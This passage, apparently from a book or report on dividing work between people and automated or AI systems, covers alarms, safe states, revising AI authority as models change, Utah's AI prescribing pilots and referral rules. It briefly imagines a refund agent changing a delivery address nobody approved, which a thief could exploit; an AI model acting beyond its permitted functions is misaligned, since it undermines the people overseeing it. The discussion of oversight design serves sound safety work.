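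Senator Markey questioned seven companies, and the answers his office published in March 2026 revealed large differences in safety practices (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The companies would not disclose how often their remote workers step in. Without that number and the length of a typical call, outsiders cannot work out whether the companies have enough staff. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings says regulators should control how companies use remote help.

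### Alarms, displays and shifts

Alarms help a supervisor notice problems sooner, but false alarms make the supervisor less willing to respond. Suppose a machine has a fault on one trip in 1,000, and its alarm detects 95% of faults but also sounds on 5% of normal trips. In 1,000 trips it sounds about 51 times, and about 50 of those alarms are false, so a supervisor who ignores them all is right 98% of the time. If the designer cuts false alarms to one normal trip in 1,000, about half of the alarms are real, and the supervisor has good reason to check each one.

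Fear of false alarms also led Uber to program a one-second delay before its software braked. Uber removed this delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum test speed of 40 km/h. A designer can often avoid choosing a single threshold by giving a quiet signal early, when the evidence is weak, and reserving the loud alarm or automatic braking for strong evidence. In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of an object ahead, and this sign of trouble was available about 5 seconds before the impact.

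A display should show what the machine is about to do, because this shortens the time needed to understand it. The officer in the F-18 incident needed to see that making the launchers ready would fire a missile. A label such as "automatic: will fire when ready" might have been enough. Uber's tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but not how the software was classifying objects in the road. Urgent warnings in a car should usually be sounds, because the supervisor ought to be looking out of the window rather than at a screen.

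Some experimental evidence supports showing supervisors more information. In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues asked people to choose between plans that a software agent proposed for a group of unmanned vehicles. People chose better when the agent also displayed its reasons and its uncertainty about the outcome, and their workload did not rise. The experiment did not test whether this information helps people notice a rare failure under time pressure.

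Shift length also matters. Uber used to allow up to ten hours of driving a day, and after the crash it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. That is an improvement, but the performance of Mackworth's participants declined within the first hour. Two people in a car could swap roles every half-hour. Frequent swaps are harder when the supervisor has to know the recent history of a process, because each person taking over needs time to catch up.

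Uber also put the second person back and installed cameras that sound an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. These cameras can detect a driver watching television, but not one who is looking at the road without paying attention to it. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check, so that staff regularly have something to find.

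### A safe state the machine can reach alone

All these measures help a person respond in time. A designer can also let the machine enter a safe state without help, where it can do little harm while it waits. For a car, this might mean pulling over and stopping.

If a machine fails 100 times and its supervisor catches a third of the failures, as people monitoring automation of constant reliability did in 1993, 67 go uncaught. Better alarms and shorter shifts might raise the supervisor's share to 80%, which would be a remarkable improvement, but 20 failures would still go uncaught. If the machine instead reaches a safe state by itself in 90 of the 100 cases, only 10 remain even if the supervisor catches none of them. The supervisor also has minutes instead of seconds to deal with the 90 cases in which the machine reaches a safe state.

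The benefit of a safe state depends on the machine detecting that it is in trouble. Uber's software did not do so until 1.2 seconds before the impact, and its designers had programmed it to wait at that point. Volvo's braking system might have worked because it used separate sensors and assessed hazards separately. A safe state should therefore have a trigger that does not rely on the system it protects against, and should not need a network connection or a human response.

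A machine's safe state also has to be safe for people other than its users. Stopping protects a robotaxi's passengers, but a car that stops in a traffic lane can hold up an ambulance. Some machines have no good safe state. A Patriot battery that holds its fire spares friendly aircraft but leaves the troops it is protecting exposed to a real missile. In such cases the designer has to rely more on limits set in advance, better information and people with enough training to use the time they have.

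An AI agent that works on a computer is usually easier to make safe than a vehicle, because it can pause without blocking a road. But stopping at the wrong moment can still do harm. If the agent stops halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, some records may be in neither. Its safe state is the last point at which the records were complete, and the designer has to make sure the software can return to that point by itself.

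## Revising a fixed allocation when the AI changes

When the shop let its agent issue refunds under supervision and required approval for deletions, it relied on the agent's error rate at the time. It also assumed that the agent would only issue refunds and delete accounts, and that the employee at the desk would keep watching as closely as on the first day. Every fixed allocation assumes that the machine, its list of functions and the user will stay the same. These assumptions may hold for decades for a relief valve in a power station, but any of them can become false within months for an AI agent.

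### How fast ability changes

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply it by about ten in a year.

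Suppose a software company lets an agent work alone on tasks of up to one hour, because it succeeds at half of them and the company can easily detect and discard the failures. If METR's trend continues and applies to the company's work, the agent will succeed at half of ten-hour tasks a year later. If the company keeps its one-hour limit, its developers will still be doing all the tasks that take between one and ten hours.

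The company should not raise the limit tenfold every year, because the rate of growth is uncertain. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of test tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from a factor of about 4.6 to about 7. Estimates for single models are even less certain, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's range for one model as 5 to 66 hours. These estimates are also for tasks that a model completes half the time, and few organisations would let a machine work unchecked at that failure rate.

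The trend may also overstate progress on ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to score them. Naam says the length of task that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implied. Both results may be right, since they come from different kinds of work. A designer should therefore measure the AI's ability on the organisation's own tasks, and do so again every few months.

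### Average scores and consistent performance

A model can also be much better at some tasks than at others that look no harder. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family. Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's ceiling, what it can do at its best, from its reliability floor, what it does every time.

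Much of this fall comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are random, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The same arithmetic applies to real jobs. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time, although it might notice and correct some mistakes on the way. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text.

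Even the wording of a question can affect whether an AI answers it correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) put school mathematics problems to 21 models in several wordings. Of the problems that the median model solved in the standard wording, it failed 18% in at least one other wording. It also solved 64% of the problems it had failed in the standard wording when they were put in at least one other way. A designer who tests each case in only one wording will miss both effects.

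AI's weakest abilities are improving too. Kelly (2026), in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, reports significant progress on the exam within six months. A list of things that AI cannot do reliably can therefore go out of date as quickly as a limit on task length.

### Unlisted functions and replaced models

An agent with an email account and a web browser can do whatever those tools allow, unlike software that only reads invoices. Suppose a customer asks a shop's refund agent to change a delivery address. The agent can do this, so it does, even though nobody has decided whether the change needs approval. A thief who has broken into a customer's account could use the agent to redirect the customer's orders.

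The designers cannot list every function of such an agent in advance, so they need a rule for unlisted actions. The safest rule is for software to block the action and refer it to a person, who decides how the agent should handle that kind of action in future. This will cause many interruptions in the first weeks and fewer later.

The model may also change without any visible sign, because many organisations rent their AI from a provider, who can replace the model while the screen and buttons stay the same. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a related concern in medicine. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, wrote in a commentary that once an AI tool is in use, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received.

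A more accurate AI can make the combined result worse until the person checking it learns where it now makes mistakes. Suppose the AI in the invoice office makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 invoices, all on handwritten ones. The clerk has learned to check these closely and catches 80% of the mistakes, so the office pays 10 wrong invoices. An update cuts the mistakes to 30, but 20 of them are now on typed invoices in foreign currencies, where the clerk catches only 20%. The clerk catches 8 of the 10 mistakes on handwritten invoices and 4 of the 20 on typed ones, so the office now pays 18 wrong invoices.

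Performance can also drift when nobody updates the model, because the cases change. A new supplier may use an unusual layout, or fraudsters may learn which requests the agent accepts.

### Users who change their habits

Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, adds that interruptions rose with experience from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

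This does not prove that experience changes people this much. Those who dislike working with an agent may give up long before 750 sessions, leaving the more trusting users. Anthropic also points out that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may have changed the settings to suit a preference they already had. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users did not intervene much more often. The increase of four percentage points is small compared with the fall in approvals.

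The longest stretches that users let the agent work uninterrupted also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic attributes it partly to growing trust. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. A designer who looked only at typical use would have missed the change, because it occurred in the sessions where users went longest without intervening.

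Anthropic has since made its automated check the default, so new users now give the agent from the start the freedom that earlier users gave it gradually. These new users may not have learned when to interrupt it.

### Two opposite mistakes

One way to get the allocation wrong is to leave people on work that the machine now does better. For example, the invoice clerk who sometimes overturns correct decisions reduced errors when the AI got 5% of invoices wrong, but adds errors once a new model gets only 0.5% wrong, even though the clerk's job has not changed.

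This mistake is easy to overlook, because an organisation rarely measures how well a machine would do work assigned to people. The office can find out by having the AI decide the same cases as its staff, without putting the AI's decisions into effect. Where the decisions differ, someone who does not know which came from the AI can then judge them.

The opposite mistake is to give the machine work because of its average score. Suppose an AI reads 98% of typed invoices correctly and 80% of handwritten ones. The seller tests it on a collection that is 5% handwritten and reports an accuracy of about 97%. In an office where 40% of invoices are handwritten, the accuracy is about 91%. Based on the seller's score, the office expects 29 errors in 1,000 invoices, but it gets 92.

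An organisation can guard against both mistakes by measuring the error rate on its own work, separately for each kind of case. This often leads to a finer division of tasks. For example, the office could stop checking typed invoices but have the clerk keep checking handwritten ones.

### A procedure for revision

Dickerson treats revision as an ordinary part of systems engineering. After allocating functions, designers check whether the system achieves its goals, look for a better allocation and reallocate if they find one. Dickerson also says that even static allocations are more accurate when designers base them on data. For AI, the difficulty is knowing when to repeat this cycle.

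The designer can begin by writing down what each allocation assumes and what would reopen the question. For the shop, with invented figures, the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence at the start | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 of 980 refunds are wrong | Staff checked 1,000 actions by a named version of the model | A new model, new instructions or new tools; more than 15 wrong refunds in 980 |
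| The agent only issues refunds and deletes accounts | A list of permitted actions, which software enforces | A repeated request for anything else |
| The employee stops about 30% of wrong refunds | A trial with planted errors | New staff, a heavier workload or slower responses to alerts |
| Nobody can restore a deleted account | The design of the database | The shop introduces a recovery period |

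The record should also set a date for review, since gradual changes in the cases or in people's habits may not trigger one. Where the boundary depends on the AI's ability, a review every three months would be reasonable at the current pace of AI progress.

After a model update, the organisation tests the new version before giving it the old version's authority. The tests should include ordinary work, rare but serious cases, earlier mistakes and requests the agent should refuse. Testers run each case several times, with different wordings, and compare the versions on each kind of case, because a higher average can hide a new weakness. They also need to watch people working with the new version. If the provider forces the update before testing is finished, the organisation can return to human approval until it is.

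If the results justify more authority, the organisation extends the AI's authority in stages. A person might first approve every action in advance, then review every action afterwards, and later check only a sample. It is best to agree on the conditions for each stage before seeing any results, when nobody is under pressure to declare a success.

Restoring human approval has to be easier than removing it. One serious failure should be enough to restore it, without a meeting. But if the shop has dismissed everyone who used to approve refunds, refunds will pile up when it switches the agent back to approval mode. The shop needs to keep enough people who know the work, or be able to suspend the service.

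### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has put a similar procedure into practice for medical AI. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the relevant regulator can together set aside a rule for one company for a limited time. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how it supervises these pilots.

On 5 October 2026 a start-up called Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments in Utah with AI. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The software scores the severity of the acne and picks one of eight creams, gels or similar treatments. Fixed rules called hard stops block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients in each stage:

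| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Review every prescription afterwards, once a week |
| After the first 500 | Check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month |

The pilot therefore starts by requiring two physicians to approve each prescription, before moving to supervision after the event. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, the pilot can move on only if the AI and the reviewing physicians agree in at least 95% of cases and the software misses no hard stops. The state office, which says pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", must also give its permission.

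Under the agreement, the company must also tell the regulators within 24 hours of a severe adverse event, a critical failure or a data breach, and return to physician approval for every case. The same should apply when the model changes, at least until the new version has passed its tests, because the earlier results came from a version that patients no longer use.

Acne is a sensible place to start because the most likely side effects, according to HealthDay, are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can usually stop using a cream before it does lasting harm. The state office requires more evidence as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to undo, and it has excluded controlled substances from every prescribing pilot so far.

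An earlier pilot by another company, Doctronic, shows why it helps to measure two kinds of error. Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the rest, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians thought 31% of these referrals were too cautious. In every 100 cases, the AI would have renewed six or seven prescriptions too readily and referred about nine patients unnecessarily.

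If a request for more information counts as disagreement, Doctronic's result would not have met Nolla's 95% condition. The state office accepts the unnecessary referrals for now. It treats a referral as a sign the tool is working correctly, and writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by making fewer referrals.

### What 100 clean cases can rule out

Suppose physicians find no errors in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1−p)¹⁰⁰. At an error rate of 3%, that chance is just under 5%, so 100 clean cases rule out a rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. They do not rule out a rate of 1%, because 100 clean cases would then occur 37% of the time.

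A handy approximation is that n clean cases rule out an error rate above 3/n. The exact figures are as follows:

| Cases without an error | Error rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | Above 22% |
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 250 | Above 1.2% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% |
| 1,250 | Above 0.24% |

All of this assumes that later patients resemble the first ones and that the physicians notice every error. Physicians who see the AI's choice before forming their own judgment may agree with it too easily.

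Nolla's condition is also looser than requiring 100 clean cases, since it allows physicians to disagree with 5 prescriptions in 100. With 5 disagreements, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. Some disagreements may be about which of two good creams is better, so the rate of harmful errors could be much lower. The reviewers should record how serious each disagreement is.

The total can also hide a high error rate for one treatment. If doctors prescribed the eight treatments equally often, each would have only 12 or 13 patients in the first stage. Twelve cases without an error would not rule out a 20% error rate for that treatment. Utah has already corrected a similar problem in Doctronic's agreement. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state office now requires 250 in each group of medicines.

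Hard stops are rarer still. If 5 of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the software catches all 5, it might still miss up to 45% of such patients in the long run. Invented patients are more useful for testing hard stops, because testers can create thousands who are pregnant or too young. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser as saying the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. In NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, Nolla reports that the AI agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests. Such tests can find rare errors that 100 patients would not reveal, but real patients may upload blurred photographs or misunderstand a question in ways the testers did not think of.

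Another Utah pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for mental health conditions, sets stricter requirements. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they check in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they check afterwards. Stricter requirements make sense when a mistake could do more serious harm.

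Monthly samples are a weak way to detect worsening performance. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 are wrong. A random sample of 100 will contain one of the 10 on average, but has about a 35% chance of containing none. The company should therefore also use other sources, such as complaints, patients' weekly progress check-ins, and extra reviews of unusual cases.

Every prescription carries a physician's identifier. After the first 500 patients, this physician may be answerable for up to 90% of prescriptions without having seen them, which comes close to a moral crumple zone. Utah reduces the risk by requiring the company to carry insurance or self-insure, and by leaving patients free to sue. The physician still needs the power to suspend the AI if the samples look bad.

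Doctors have objected to the pilots. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, which the board had learned about only after the state signed the agreement. The state refused, though it later removed two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before starting, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards doctors must meet when they practise alone. Nolla's pilot can test this for mild acne, but good results there would be weak evidence about diseases where a wrong diagnosis is dangerous.

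### Reasons to keep an allocation fixed

Frequent revision has its own drawbacks. The NRC staff's review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, found strong support in the literature for letting allocations vary, but it also notes that people benefit when a machine behaves predictably. An employee who knows that every deletion needs their approval will notice if one happens without it. If the rule changes every few weeks, the employee may mistake a missing request for another change in the rule.

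People also have to learn each new division of work. If 50 employees each need four hours of training, a change takes 200 hours, not counting the mistakes they make while old habits fade. An update that saves only 150 hours of work before the next change would not be worth a new allocation. It may be better to combine several small improvements into one revision.

Certification is another reason to keep an allocation fixed. A regulator approves a reactor's control system or a medical device on evidence about a particular machine with particular human duties, so changing either may mean repeating part of the certification work. An organisation that does revise its allocation should keep a dated record of every version so that investigators can tell who was responsible for a function when something went wrong.

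Sometimes the organisation can keep the machine fixed instead, because many providers let customers stay on a particular version of a model for a time. The tests then stay valid longer, but the organisation goes without improvements and must move when the provider withdraws the old version. Fixing the version also does not address changes in the cases or the users.

Some allocations don't depend on what the machine can do. If a law requires a person to authorise an attack, or a shop wants a person to answer for every deleted account, a more accurate model is no reason to reopen the decision. Limits based on how much harm an action can do, and whether anyone can undo it, also last longer than limits based on ability. Every few months, the shop could revise the agent's freedom to issue small refunds, while leaving the rule that a person must approve deletions unchanged for years.

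## Letting the allocation vary during operation

Conditions can change many times between revisions. The shop's agent may handle ten refunds in one hour and three hundred in the next, and the employee who supervises it may be alert in the morning and tired by evening. A dynamic allocation lets the division of work change with these conditions while the system is running.

### Who makes the switch and what triggers it

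With adaptable automation, such as cruise control, the person changes the allocation, and with adaptive automation the machine does. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the NRC, follow most of the literature in calling both kinds "adaptive" and treating the person's command as one of several triggers for a change. Readers of these studies therefore have to check whether the person or the machine changed the allocation.

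| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's command | A reactor operator selects manual, semi-automated or automatic operation | Asking for help is extra work, often at a busy moment |
| An event | A reactor's control system returns to manual operation when the turbine trips | The event may not show how well the operator is coping |
| Workload | Software helps an air traffic controller who has begun to neglect a less important task | Workload is hard to measure during real work |
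| Performance | Software starts to pick out targets when a person misses too many changes on a map | Help arrives only after performance has dropped |
| Physiological signs | Software takes over part of a task when brain activity suggests overload | The signals change quickly, and speech or emotion can disturb them |
| The machine's uncertainty | An AI passes a case to a person when it is likely to be wrong | The AI may misjudge how likely it is to be wrong |

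The designer also has to choose a threshold for every trigger except a command. Suppose software takes over part of a job when a workload score rises above 70 and hands it back when the score falls below 70. If the score wavers between 68 and 72, the work may change hands every few seconds. Two thresholds, such as 70 for taking over and 50 for handing back, would prevent this. A short delay to see whether the change lasts, which Taylor and colleagues suggested in 2013, would also prevent it.

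O'Hara and Higgins found very little research on where to set thresholds or how long each setting should last. In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes concluded that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for reviewing control rooms is insufficient for judging triggers and the settings they switch between.

### Experiments on moving tasks

In the 1993 flight simulation described earlier, people monitoring consistent automation missed most of its failures. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether briefly giving the task back to people would help. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand for three half-hour sessions while software monitored the engines.

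In the middle of the second session, one group had to monitor the engines without the software for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had monitored poorly until then had to do this. For everyone else, the software did the task throughout. All the groups caught few of the software's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, the first two groups caught significantly more, an improvement that O'Hara and Higgins put at about 66%.

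In the experiment's first group, control of the task switched at a fixed time, regardless of what the participants were doing. That group improved too, so although the experiment is often cited in support of adaptive automation, an office might get much of the benefit from a simple timetable. The result is more encouraging than the Polish colonoscopy figures, but it concerns how well people monitor a machine, not whether they keep a skill for months.

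*The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) varied how much the computer did and for how long. Participants tracked and eliminated moving targets while watching a gauge as a second task. Automation at a low, intermediate or high level was on for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and the researchers compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, had 30 participants.

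The level of automation mattered most for the main task. People performed best at a low level and had the best situation awareness at an intermediate one, but their better awareness did not improve their performance. The share of time with automation mattered most for the gauge, which people watched better when the computer handled the main task for longer. The level that gave the best performance overall did not do so at the most favourable share of time, so a designer cannot expect to find the best combination by choosing the level and the schedule separately.

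In both experiments the schedule was largely fixed, so they provide little evidence on whether switching at the right moment helps. A 2003 experiment by Sebok and colleagues, described by O'Hara and Higgins, is a better test. Students tracked a moving target, and one group received help when their brain activity indicated a rising workload. A second group received help on the same schedule as the first, regardless of their own workload, and a third received it at random. The first group tracked better and reported less workload than the other two, which suggests that the timing itself helped.

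Other results are less favourable. In 2011 Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found that switching between levels of automation made performance worse when people were already busy, perhaps because it distracted them. Several of the positive studies compared adaptive automation only with manual work, so they cannot show whether people benefited from the switching or would have done just as well with automation that was always on.

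Two simulation studies offer some evidence on whether the operator or the machine should make the switch. Kidwell and colleagues (2012) had students supervise several simulated vehicles and compared switching on command with switching triggered by performance. Students who gave the command performed better and felt more confident, but had a higher workload. In a 2013 simulation of a robot arm, Li and colleagues let either the operator or a drop in performance change the level of automation, and let the operator override the machine's changes. This mixture generally gave better performance and a lower workload than the alternatives, including a fixed allocation. Participants still preferred their own commands to the machine's switches, which sometimes confused them.

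### The NRC staff's literature review

The NRC staff's review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, published in December 2025, appears to settle the question in favour of dynamic allocation. The reviewers searched for work on function allocation published since 1983 and found 8,729 different records. They cut these to 2,088 by title and to 638 by abstract, then read the full texts. They added 44 sources from the papers' reference lists, for a final set of 123.

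Of these, 111 discussed how to keep people in the loop, and all of them favoured dynamic over static allocation. They argued that dynamic allocation helps people stay aware of the situation, manage their workload, keep their skills and take over smoothly. Most supported having the person control the switching, partly to avoid surprises. They differed on which signs should trigger a switch when the person does not command it.

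This complete agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers counted papers, not experimental results. About 39% of the 123 sources were purely qualitative, describing ways to divide work without measuring them. A paper that proposes a dynamic scheme will naturally favour one. O'Hara and Higgins reviewed the experiments individually and found that dynamic allocation generally improved performance but had mixed effects on workload and situation awareness. They found only one experiment that directly tested whether it helps people notice when automation fails, the 1996 study with the ten minutes of manual work. Most participants in the experiments were students using simplified simulations.

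The reviewers also dropped the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 records, and they name function allocation itself as one of the topics too large to screen. They probably found the best-known papers through reference lists, but this method favours work that like-minded authors already cite. The review excluded medical studies, and it excluded driving on the grounds that a driver's tasks differ too much from a reactor operator's. Dickerson's slides, however, list driving among the eligible fields. Drivers sometimes have only seconds to take over, so leaving them out removes some of the cases where switching is most dangerous.

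The review's preference for human control of switching matches practice in the nuclear industry. In 2020 O'Hara and Higgins reported that the industry's dynamic systems all relied on the operator's command to switch. One of them, in General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, lets the operator choose between three levels of automation for normal operation. It cannot change a safety system, so it prompts the operator to do so by hand.

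### Referring single cases to a person

A system can also allocate work case by case, without changing anyone's role for an hour or a shift. The designer then needs a rule for which cases the machine should refer to a person.

Suppose an AI in the invoice office decides whether to pay each invoice, and estimates its own chance of being wrong. Four numbers matter:

- m is the AI's chance of being wrong on this invoice.
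- h is the clerk's chance of being wrong on it.
- L is the loss from a wrong decision.
- c is the cost of the clerk's review.

If the AI decides, the expected loss is m·L. If the clerk decides, it is h·L, plus c for the clerk's time. The AI should therefore refer the invoice when

m·L > h·L + c, or equivalently m > h + c/L.

If a wrong decision costs £500, the clerk is wrong 3% of the time and a review costs £5, the threshold is 0.03 + 5/500, or 4%. At that point the AI's expected loss is £20, the same as the clerk's expected loss of £15 plus £5 for the review.

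The rule is most useful when the AI's mistakes are concentrated in a few recognisable cases. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of error on each of 900 invoices and a 10% chance on each of another 100.

| Who decides | Expected errors | Losses from errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides all 1,000 | 19 | £9,500 | £0 | £9,500 |
| Clerk decides all 1,000 | 30 | £15,000 | £5,000 | £20,000 |
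| AI refers the 100 difficult ones | 12 | £6,000 | £500 | £6,500 |

The clerk is less accurate than the AI overall, but referring the right invoices to the clerk still saves £3,000.

The reasoning goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed when a machine that recognises printed characters should refuse to name one. Chow's rule is to refuse when the chance of error exceeds the cost of refusing divided by the loss from an error. An office that counted only the £5 review as the cost of refusing would get a threshold of 1%, and would refer many invoices that the AI handles better than the clerk. Adding the £15 expected loss from the clerk's mistakes brings the threshold back to 4%.

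Chow's rule applies the same penalty for refusing to every case, but people find some cases harder than others. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed a method called learning to defer. Developers train the system on past cases that include both the right answer and a person's decision. The system learns to decide cases itself and to predict which ones the person will get right. It may refer an easy-looking invoice that clerks handle well and keep a difficult one that clerks handle even worse than it does. The records of people's decisions can become misleading when new staff arrive.

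### When the referral rule fails

The rule depends on good calibration, meaning that the AI's estimates of its own error match how often it is wrong. If the AI estimates a 2% chance of error on each of 100 invoices and the true figure is 8%, it keeps them all. The expected losses are then £4,000, while referring the invoices would have cost £2,000. The office can check calibration by collecting invoices that the AI rated at about 2% and having someone establish the right answers. There should be about 10 errors in 500 such invoices, so 40 would be a clear warning that the AI's estimates are too low. The office has to repeat the check when the model changes.

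Staff time is also limited. If the rule refers 100 invoices an hour and the clerk can review only 40, the other 60 pile up or the clerk rushes. Suppose rushing raises the clerk's error rate from 3% to 8%. The threshold then rises to 9%, so many of the referrals that caused the rush are no longer worth making. A better rule sends the clerk the 40 invoices where a review is expected to save the most and lets the AI decide the rest, or holds them if a mistake would be serious. When all the invoices have the same value and are equally hard for the clerk, these are the 40 with the highest chance of AI error.

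The clerk's error rate also depends on which cases the clerk sees. An office might measure an error rate of 3% on a normal mixture of invoices, then refer only smudged, handwritten or disputed ones, on which the clerk is wrong 12% of the time. For an invoice where the AI has a 10% chance of error, the expected loss is £50 if the AI handles it and £65 if the clerk does, including the cost of the review, so referring it increases the expected loss. The office should therefore measure the clerk's error rate on referred cases.

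Someone who sees only difficult cases may also forget what a normal one looks like. The office could send the clerk some routine invoices too, which would also reveal mistakes the AI makes with confidence. By the figures above, each routine invoice costs £15 more when the clerk decides it than when the AI does, so sending 20 would add £300.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested this kind of allocation in a national screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. In the trial, an AI system assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them, as Lund University explains.

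The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores from 8 to 10 they could also see the AI's marks. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. Unlike in the invoice office, the AI never decided a case alone. It referred examinations for extra human attention, and radiologists still saw ordinary cases as well as difficult ones.

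The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. This is about the expected drop, since giving 90 of every 100 examinations one reader instead of two cuts readings from 200 to 110. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, with no significant increase in false alarms.

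The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that did not detect them and the next one due, or within two years if there is no next one. The trial used this measure because finding more cancers does not prove that screening misses fewer dangerous ones, as some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

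| Measure | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit, an 18% increase, meets that condition. The trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes no change. But getting results at least about as good with little more than half the reading is a considerable achievement.

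The trial gives less support to dynamic allocation in particular. It compared a varying allocation with AI against a fixed one without AI, so the benefit could have come from the AI's marks and scores rather than from varying the number of readers. O'Hara and Higgins found the same weakness in many laboratory studies. A fixed allocation with AI can also work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist with AI detected at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. Using AI in place of the second radiologist for every examination would halve the number of human readings. To find out whether varying the number of readers is better, researchers would have to compare varying and fixed allocations that both use AI.

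### Confusion, surprise and bad timing

Switching between human and machine control is riskier in the middle of a task. Radiologists in the Swedish trial never had to take over halfway through reading an image. One danger is mode confusion, when a person believes that a machine is in one mode, or setting, while it is in another. For example, the Patriot officer ordered the launchers to "ready" without realising that they would fire.

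In 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The same autopilot knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. One explanation that French investigators considered likely is that the crew meant to descend at 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in the rate mode and took the plane down at 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times as fast as they intended.

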